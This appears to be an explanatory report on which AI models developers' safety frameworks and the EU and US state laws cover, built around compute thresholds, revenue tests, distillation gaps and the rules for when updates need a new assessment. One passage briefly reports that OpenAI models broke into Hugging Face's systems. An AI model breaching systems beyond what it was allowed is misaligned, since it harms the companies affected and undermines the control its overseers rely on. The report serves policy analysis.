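# Which AI Models a Developer's Safety Framework Covers, and How Much Risk It Accepts

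## What a safety framework is and how its parts connect

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, measure and limit the catastrophic risks of its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these documents deal with rare and very large harms. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) gives chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems as the usual examples. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which it describes as somewhat arbitrary.

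Developers write frameworks largely for abilities that no model yet has, so the frameworks are conditional. If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that this "if-then" structure keeps developers from building safeguards too early and settles in advance when the safeguards must be in place.

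A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the tools, instructions and software around it. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous once it can run code on a network. Deployment means putting a model or system to use, whether for the public or for a few chosen customers. Internal deployment is use inside the company that built the model, whether or not the company later releases it.

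A risk domain is a class of harm, such as cyberattacks. Within a domain, developers describe threat scenarios, which are ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In one of Meta's scenarios, a small group of low- or moderately skilled people becomes able to carry out complex laboratory work with biological agents. Uplift is how much more likely or able people are to cause the harm with the model than without it. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting who may use it and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the network) from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place.

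### One model's passage through a framework

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how these parts work together. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. METR, a research organisation that helped originate such frameworks, quotes both definitions in its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

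In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated no earlier model above High. On 7 August 2026, after several days of internal tests on its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

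OpenAI had not shown that Astra met the definition, but it acted on the possibility that it did. Because the Critical level applies during development, the measures affected OpenAI's own staff first. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored the model's reasoning for risky actions in every agentic use, including training and evaluation. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

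Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI had also halted two weeks of reinforcement-learning training (training by trial and reward) aimed at deployment, and was holding back its largest planned run of that kind. The framework was probably only part of the reason for these pauses, since OpenAI also tied them to an incident in which its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models involved. OpenAI said at the same time that it would rewrite the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% more computation to the training runs where it is now mandatory.

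On 1 September, with more evidence, OpenAI replaced "cannot rule out" with a firm finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated the model Critical, the first to receive that rating. Two days later, the company released it with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Organisations in an access programme got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. It conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate work to repair vulnerabilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

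OpenAI could still release the model under the framework's highest rating, but only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI decides what is sufficient, and its decision can differ between products. In November, the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that only a small group of vetted customers could use it at first.

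### From one company's promise to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, the same year METR introduced the idea. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a later version, describes the original as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Google DeepMind published its own policy in May 2024, and Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, did so in July.

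On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, reproduces the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promise to define thresholds at which "severe risks posed by a model or system, unless adequately mitigated ...". They also promise to explain how they chose these thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate. They may continue to develop and deploy a model only if they judge that the risk remaining after safeguards will stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard can achieve that, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

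This promise is demanding, but it lets each company set its own threshold. A company can define the threshold in terms of capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment setting or something else, as long as it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed it. In December 2025, METR counted twelve published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine contained capability thresholds. All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only eight stated conditions for halting development.

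Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents but now have a legal role in California and the European Union. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can meet them by signing a Code of Practice under which it supplies a framework to the EU's AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Californian law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to prefer vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

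Some companies have responded by keeping two sets of documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its policy. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, compares and grades AI companies, reports that five leading developers issued or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. It found that the frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clarity about who decides.

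Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic's own policy has separated what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to follow the recommendations if other developers don't. Its reason, given in the current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the world may be less safe if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue. The policy now centres on a Risk Report every three to six months, in which Anthropic analyses the risk left after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest being 3.4, in force since July 2026, so a reader needs to know which version is meant.

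### The chain of decisions

Any company's safety framework has to answer six questions, and each answer limits the next. The risk of biological weapons is a useful example.

1. Which models does the framework cover? The developer settles which models, and which uses of them, must go through the procedure at all.
2. Which harms count? It chooses risk domains and writes threat scenarios for them, for instance a novice who produces a known pathogen.
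3. How much risk is acceptable? It fixes a tolerance, ideally as a probability of a harm of given severity over a given time.
4. What threshold stands for that level? OpenAI's High threshold in biology is meaningful help for someone with a basic technical background in creating a known threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021. This is a threshold stated as uplift, with a baseline.
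5. Which tests does the developer run? For its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, tested how far it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public biology benchmark.
6. What does the company decide? It may proceed, add safeguards and reassess the residual risk, narrow the release, or stop.

The fourth step matters more than it seems to. Nobody can observe the probability that a model will contribute to an epidemic, so the threshold uses something a company can observe, such as whether novices with the model complete a laboratory task more often than novices without it. To know that the threshold is the right one, a developer would need a risk model covering how many people might try to cause an epidemic, how often they would succeed with the AI's help, how much the safeguards would reduce that, and how bad the result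 would be. Stelling and colleagues therefore want developers to set thresholds in pairs, one for the danger and one for the effectiveness of the safeguards, and to argue that a model meeting both stays within the tolerance.

In practice, companies tend to start at step four. They describe an alarming ability and attach safeguards to it without stating how much risk is acceptable. Their choice of safeguards still implies a tolerance, because they accept whatever risk remains. But outsiders have no stated level to check the safeguards against, and they cannot easily see when a company relaxes its standard from one version to the next.

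### Why scope depends on tolerance

A safety framework's scope is applied first, and the later parts apply only to the models it covers. If a model is wrongly left out, nobody checks it against the thresholds, however good they are. But the choice of scope depends on how much risk the developer accepts. A developer has good grounds for leaving a model out only if the model's risk is below the tolerance, with some margin for error. A developer that tolerates less risk must therefore cover more models.

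The risks from excluded models also add up. Suppose a company's risk tolerance applies to everything it does, and it exempts twenty models that each carry a tenth of the tolerated risk. If the risks are small and independent, the twenty models together carry about twice the risk the company said it would accept, even though each exemption looks reasonable on its own.

An exemption for low-risk models is meant to spare the developer an assessment, but the developer learns how risky a model is by assessing it. Developers and legislators therefore rely on proxies, which are features of a model that can be established easily beforehand and should rise and fall with its risk. If a proxy catches a harmless model, the company does some unnecessary testing and notices the expense. If it misses a dangerous model, no one would notice, at least until someone uses the model to do harm. This difference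 is a reason to set the threshold low.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the proxy that appears in law. A company can estimate it before training begins, but it is a poor guide to the abilities that further training or better tools may add later. To allow for this, the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy called for a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective" compute, which counts more efficient training methods as well as more computation, or six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model.

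Novelty is another proxy, because a company that has assessed one model can treat a near copy as known. Anthropic now publishes a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Reusing an earlier analysis saves work, but any mistakes in it carry over to the new model's clearance.

The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so the boundary moves whenever the best models improve. A frontier model from 2024 may fall outside the definition two years later, although it can help a malicious user just as much as before. Excluding it makes sense if someone has already found its risk tolerable, or if one accepts that better models elsewhere make it irrelevant, but its age alone doesn't establish either.

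For models that it uses only internally, Anthropic's current policy comes close to defining scope directly by risk instead of by proxies. Its Risk Reports must include such a model if the company determines that the model could pose certain risks significantly greater than those of models in earlier reports. Anthropic must therefore make a preliminary judgement about the model's risks before the report examines them. Perhaps for this reason, the policy also requires the reports to include any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, regardless of that judgement.

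## How laws use training compute and revenue to decide who is covered

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which models their safety rules cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations. The three states set theirs at 10^26 and also consider the developer's revenue, which exempts smaller companies from most of the duties.

### The tests in the four laws

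Under the EU's AI Act, a model must first count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the rule of thumb that a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't count even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, while a model trained with less compute than the threshold counts if it is competent at a wide range of tasks. The guidelines don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

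EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. Its provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market under its own name, must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends.

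In the notice, the provider may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so contesting the presumption doesn't delay them. The Commission may also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models.

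California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and has a wide range of possible uses. Anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share its controlling owner, so a corporate group can't avoid the revenue test by placing its AI work in a small subsidiary.

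Only large frontier developers must have a framework. Smaller ones must still publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but she objected that the bill lacked specificity and agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's compute and revenue figures in nearly the same words.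 It exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

The Illinois General Assembly followed with Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same training compute and revenue thresholds. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share a common template, and Illinois adds a mandatory independent audit.

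| Law | Compute figure | Revenue figure | Compute that counts | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | None | Cumulative training compute | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement with fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million a year, with affiliates, for the framework duty | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | 1 January 2026 |
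| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Same as California | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and yearly audit from 1 January 2028 |

The states' definitions have no equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation. A general-purpose model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained with 9 × 10^25 isn't, regardless of what either can do. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

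### Estimating a model's compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on any one token, N is the number in use. A developer can also calculate C by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and the speed they actually reached.

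Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just below the EU's threshold and well below the states'. A second company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold but only about a quarter of the states'. To reach 10^26 operations with the same number of parameters, the company would need about 83 trillion tokens.

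These figures cover only the initial training run. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the developer trains it on the ones that score well. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changes the total. A billion tokens of it would add 6 × 10^20 operations to the smaller model, less than a ten-thousandth of its initial training compute.

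Reinforcement learning can matter much more. Suppose the first company has its model write 1.5 trillion tokens of practice answers and then trains on all of them. The training adds 9 × 10^23 operations, which brings the total to 9.9 × 10^24, still below the EU's line. Writing the answers also takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3 × 10^23 operations. If those count too, the total is 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. The EU test uses the word "cumulative", which supports the higher figure. The state laws include "reinforcement learning" by name, but it is unclear from their definitions whether that covers writing the practice answers.

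Outsiders can seldom check these calculations, because developers often keep the size of their models and training data secret. California's transparency reports must include a model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not its training compute. Developers send their EU notices to the Commission. Any outside count of the models above 10^25 or 10^26 therefore depends on guesses about model and data size, and is least reliable for models near either threshold. New York will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed its required disclosure statement, but the list will not show how many models they have.

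### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many companies build products by training another developer's model further. In the EU, such a company becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, by the law firm Freshfields, the Commission assumes a change is significant when the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original model's training.

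A third of the invented model's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A company would have to train the model on almost 7 trillion more tokens to use that much compute, so nearly all fine-tuning stays well below the threshold. The Commission intended this, and its FAQ describes the threshold as high enough to leave most modifiers without a provider's duties.

If a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the original developer used, it compares its own compute with a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model poses systemic risk, and with a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. Freshfields makes clear that these figures are substitutes for a missing number, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* presents them as the thresholds themselves. For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the substitute is stricter than the real threshold, which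 would be a third of that larger number.

A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only its changes and the data it added. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

Under the one-third rule, if a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, another company could use up to 10^26 FLOP to modify it before the Commission would assume a significant change. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The rule also measures the amount of training, not its effect. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take very little compute, even though it removes one of the main safeguards.

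The state laws contain no one-third rule. In California and New York, a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model seems to fall outside the law unless its own training uses an enormous amount of compute, because both states define a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". On a strict reading, even a lightly modified frontier model might still count as a new frontier model, because the state laws' definitions count the original run together with any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

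### What a compute test misses

Distillation is probably the clearest gap. A developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, and the small model acquires much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the training compute. Suppose the second company uses its model to write 5 trillion tokens and trains a new 20-billion-parameter model on them. The training takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Even counting the 2 × 10^24 operations the large model used to write the text, the total is only about a quarter of the EU's threshold.

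New York's legislators seem to have recognized this problem. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original Act also covered some models with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to a frontier model if their compute costs exceeded $5 million. That clause appears to address distillation, but the amended Act doesn't include it.

Training compute also excludes the computation used to run a finished model. A user can let the model work longer on a problem, or run it many times and keep the best result. If a model succeeds at a difficult task in 1% of independent attempts, a user who can check the results automatically has a 95% chance of finding at least one success in 300 attempts. For risks such as the discovery of software flaws, where results are often easy to check, training compute may therefore greatly understate what a well-funded attacker could do with a model.

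Training methods also improve. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented rate), a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the EU's threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train models above the threshold. Over time, a fixed threshold can therefore miss dangerous models that were trained efficiently, while covering ordinary ones that used a lot of compute.

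Changing the compute threshold wouldn't help with models that have dangerous narrow skills but may take little compute to train, such as a model that only designs biological molecules. The EU's and the states' definitions both require a model to be general, so a sufficiently narrow model isn't covered at any size. For example, under the Commission's guidelines, a model that only forecasts weather or simulates physical systems isn't general-purpose even if its training compute is ten times the 10^23 criterion.

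California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The EU can respond sooner by designating a model, but only after the Commission learns of the danger.

### Why legislators use it anyway

A developer can estimate training compute in advance, which gives it time to prepare its assessments, and an inspector with access to its records could check the figure. A capability test would come closer to what legislators care about, but a developer can't run one on a model that doesn't exist yet, and two competent evaluators may disagree about the result. The Commission's guidelines say that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. They call it an "imperfect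 proxy" but the most suitable approach for now.

These advantages closely match the criteria that California's Department of Technology must weigh in its yearly review: whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A replacement for compute would have to do well on all three, and capability tests currently don't.

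*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on what specialists think of the idea. Researchers at the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI invited 379 experts, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI advisers and 111 were researchers outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 took part and 116 finished the questionnaire. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The team also held a six-question open consultation, which drew 45 people.

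The experts agreed only weakly that some thresholds should use training compute (an average of 0.28, against 1.13 for thresholds based on capabilities together with safeguards), and they disagreed with each other more on this statement than on any other in the survey. They agreed much more firmly that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using it to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.68). If a model exceeds a compute threshold, they thought the company should carry out further risk assessments (0.97) and notify an independent public body (0.79).

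Experts from the private sector leaned slightly against using compute as a filter (−0.17), while the other experts were clearly in favour (0.79). Companies would bear the burden of the extra scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap, but people who train models may also have technical reasons to distrust compute as a measure.

In the consultation, 25 people objected that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and 14 objected that a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. But 19 valued the chance to assess a system before it is developed and deployed. One participant warned that a threshold set too high becomes "a decorative measure". Most of those who discussed compute (26 people) wanted it used alongside other kinds of threshold, and only three thought it was enough alone.

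The results fit the EU's use of compute better than the states', because in the EU a provider or the Commission can bring in other evidence about a model. But they are weak support for any particular number. The survey didn't ask participants to choose between 10^25 and 10^26, and they tended to reject a single compute threshold (−0.53) but only weakly favored having at least two (0.24). Schuett and colleagues also caution that their questions may have suggested that thresholds are desirable. They invited particular experts instead of drawing a random sample, and the answers date from 2024, before any of the three state laws existed.

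### Regulating the company instead of the model

Applying the law to companies instead of models would close some of the gaps in a compute test. A company's security, internal controls and willingness to delay a release affect every model it builds. A duty on the whole company would also cover its distilled and efficient models, and the company would gain nothing by stopping a training run just short of 10^26 operations. It is easy to tell from a company's accounts whether it is large enough to be covered.

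Revenue, however, is a poor measure of danger. A start-up that had raised several billion dollars from investors, had sales of $40 million and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer under the state laws, but not a large one. It would not need a safety framework, even though its model might be as capable as any other. The revenue test also takes effect late because it uses the preceding calendar year, so a company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2028.

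New York's original Act would have treated the start-up differently because, Mondaq reports, it defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) adds that a frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. Spending on training tracks a company's capacity to build a dangerous model more closely than revenue does, but revenue shows whether the company can afford to comply. Adopting California's revenue threshold made New York's law more consistent with California's, but it excluded rich companies with little revenue.

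The state laws remain a compromise between the two approaches. A company needs a framework only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and also meets the revenue threshold. The framework then only has to cover the company's frontier models. A large developer's model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside the framework California requires, but it would be above the EU's threshold, which applies if the company offers the model there. In California, whether anyone assesses that model depends on the developer's own policy.

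## Which releases and updates developers' own frameworks cover

Under its own policy, each leading developer decides whether a release needs a new assessment by comparing it with models it has already assessed, rather than by applying a fixed compute threshold. How much a release must differ to need a new assessment varies by framework.

The frameworks also differ in what they require once a release is covered. OpenAI must test a covered release but doesn't always have to publish the results. The Anthropic and Meta rules described here mainly govern what those companies must publish. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a company skipped its tests.

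The table compares five companies. Google DeepMind's row describes the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025. Microsoft's describes its Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025 (a later OpenAI document has the same title). Either company may have changed its rules since. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of its framework, previously called the Frontier AI Framework.

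| Company | What brings a release in | What leaves it out | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses | No plausible chance, or an existing report that still applies | Safety Advisory Group, in unclear cases |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Public deployment, for the periodic Risk Report; a significant rise in capability, for a separate analysis | Withdrawal before the report's coverage date; no significant rise in capability | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
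| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3 | First external deployment of a new frontier model; later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Later versions without such a change | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | A model trained from scratch; a substantial increase in compute; changes that materially increase relevant capabilities | Non-material changes, which keep the earlier risk level | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk |
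| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Frontier-level results on a first set of general benchmarks | Results below that level | Executive officers or their delegates |

Microsoft's approach is the most mechanical because a model's general ability determines whether Microsoft looks closely for dangerous abilities. This saves work if general and dangerous abilities rise together, but Microsoft could miss a dangerous skill in a model with modest general scores. The table omits xAI because its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 focuses on limits for benchmark results and gives little guidance on which updates need a new assessment.

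### OpenAI: a plausible chance of reaching a threshold

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a deployment only if the deployment has a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold and no Safeguards Report already addresses the risks that go with that threshold. A Safeguards Report is an internal document that sets out how a deployment could lead to severe harm, which protections apply, how well they work and how much risk remains.

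Suppose OpenAI has a report for a model at the High level in biology, then builds another model with about the same biological ability, for the same customers and with the same protections. The general rule doesn't require a new report on biology. But the rule does cover the new model if it might also reach High in cybersecurity, for which no report exists.

OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

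- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system, even one used only internally, that substantially extends the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how it deploys an existing model, if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply
- an incremental update or distilled model with an unexpectedly significant increase in capability

If a release clearly belongs to the first group, OpenAI can't exclude it by arguing that it probably doesn't reach any threshold. But the testing rules don't define "frontier model", and the two examples don't show where the category ends. A company with several product lines can apply the term only to its strongest model or to every new model near the top of the market.

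The last example is circular, because OpenAI can't know that an update is unexpectedly capable until it has measured the update somehow. The framework provides for automated tests that can be run often, but requires them only for models that are already covered. In practice, some informal measurement has to come before the formal decision about whether the update is covered, and the framework doesn't set a minimum for that measurement.

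The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders from several departments, makes the final decision when coverage is unclear. OpenAI promises to release information about its results for "major deployments", another term it leaves undefined, so a minor release could go through the whole procedure without OpenAI publishing the results.

These rules date from April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organizes protections by stage. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After external release, it guards against misuse at scale.

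### Anthropic: everything periodically, large advances at once

Under section 3.1 of version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, whatever their size and whether they are new or updated. The report also covers some internal models.

Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in July 2026 so that its staff would not have to work very recent changes into a long report at short notice. The change also means that a new model can go longer without being covered. If a report with a coverage date of 1 January appears on 31 January, Anthropic can leave out a model released on 2 January. The next report may not appear until the end of July, almost seven months after the release. A public model that Anthropic introduced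 and withdrew between two coverage dates wouldn't have to appear in any report.

That wait would be too long for a large advance. Anthropic must therefore publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model it determines to be "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. These risks are chemical and biological weapons production, automated research and development, and sabotage by misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) or another public document.

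The word "all" means that Anthropic compares a new model with the most capable model it has analysed. A new version of a small, cheap model may therefore need no separate analysis, even if it is far better than the version it replaces. This is reasonable if the most capable model was safe to release to the same users with the same protections, but less so if the small model has weaker safeguards or will run in places where the large one was too expensive or too slow.

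The standard for comparison also changes, because each more capable model that Anthropic analyses in a system card becomes the new standard. An earlier promise used a fixed standard, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) explains on its page of policy updates that when it launched that model, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded it. Anthropic made the promise because it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgement had become more subjective than it liked. Claude Opus 4.6 received such a report in February 2026. If Anthropic released ten small improvements in a row, each model clearly past Opus 4.5 would need a report under the earlier promise, but perhaps none would need a separate analysis under the changing standard.

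The models in a Risk Report don't necessarily get equal attention. Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and a model called "Model 2", and covers the remaining models in about a page. This is sensible if those two models are the most dangerous, but readers have only a short passage from which to judge whether they are.

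The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each report. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy, presumably including how much improvement counts as "significant".

### Meta: a list of releases

Meta promises a published "preparedness report" for each closed or open release of what it calls Frontier AI. A closed release lets people use the model without obtaining its weights, and an open release gives them the weights. Meta lists the circumstances that call for a report, with the qualification "as appropriate":

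1. It releases a new model that it has pre-trained from scratch.
2. It significantly updates a released model, and either the computing resources have grown substantially or the model has crossed a relevant risk threshold.
3. It changes a released model in ways that materially increase its capabilities in the domains the framework tracks.
4. It considers a report appropriate for some other reason, such as a new legal requirement.

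For updates, Meta compares the total computing used to train the new version with the total for the last version that had a published report, so it can't avoid the rule by splitting a large update into small ones. Suppose Meta trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, publishes a report, and then makes four updates of 10^25 operations each. Each update adds 20% or less to the previous version's total, but the fourth brings the total to 9 × 10^25, which is 80% more than the version in the report. Meta doesn't say how much growth counts as substantial, but it would be hard to argue that 80% doesn't.

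Models with non-material changes inherit the risk level of the earlier model. Because small changes add up, this rule is sound only if Meta applies the same safeguard here and judges each change against the last version it properly assessed. If each of ten updates raised a model's success rate on some dangerous task by 4% relative to the version before, the final version would succeed about 48% more often than the original, yet each update could look immaterial when compared only with its immediate predecessor.

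Meta also assesses some models before a "controlled deployment", a trial in which a limited percentage of users receive the model. It makes a preliminary assessment if the model is reasonably likely to be more capable in the catastrophic risk areas than earlier releases or trials. If the model turns out to pose materially more risk than Meta's earlier assessments indicated, Meta must address that risk before the trial begins. Meta makes the findings public only when it fully releases the model and publishes the accompanying report.

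### When a changed model counts as new

Most releases are existing models that a company has fine-tuned, shrunk, connected to tools or offered to different people. Each kind of change can affect risk differently.

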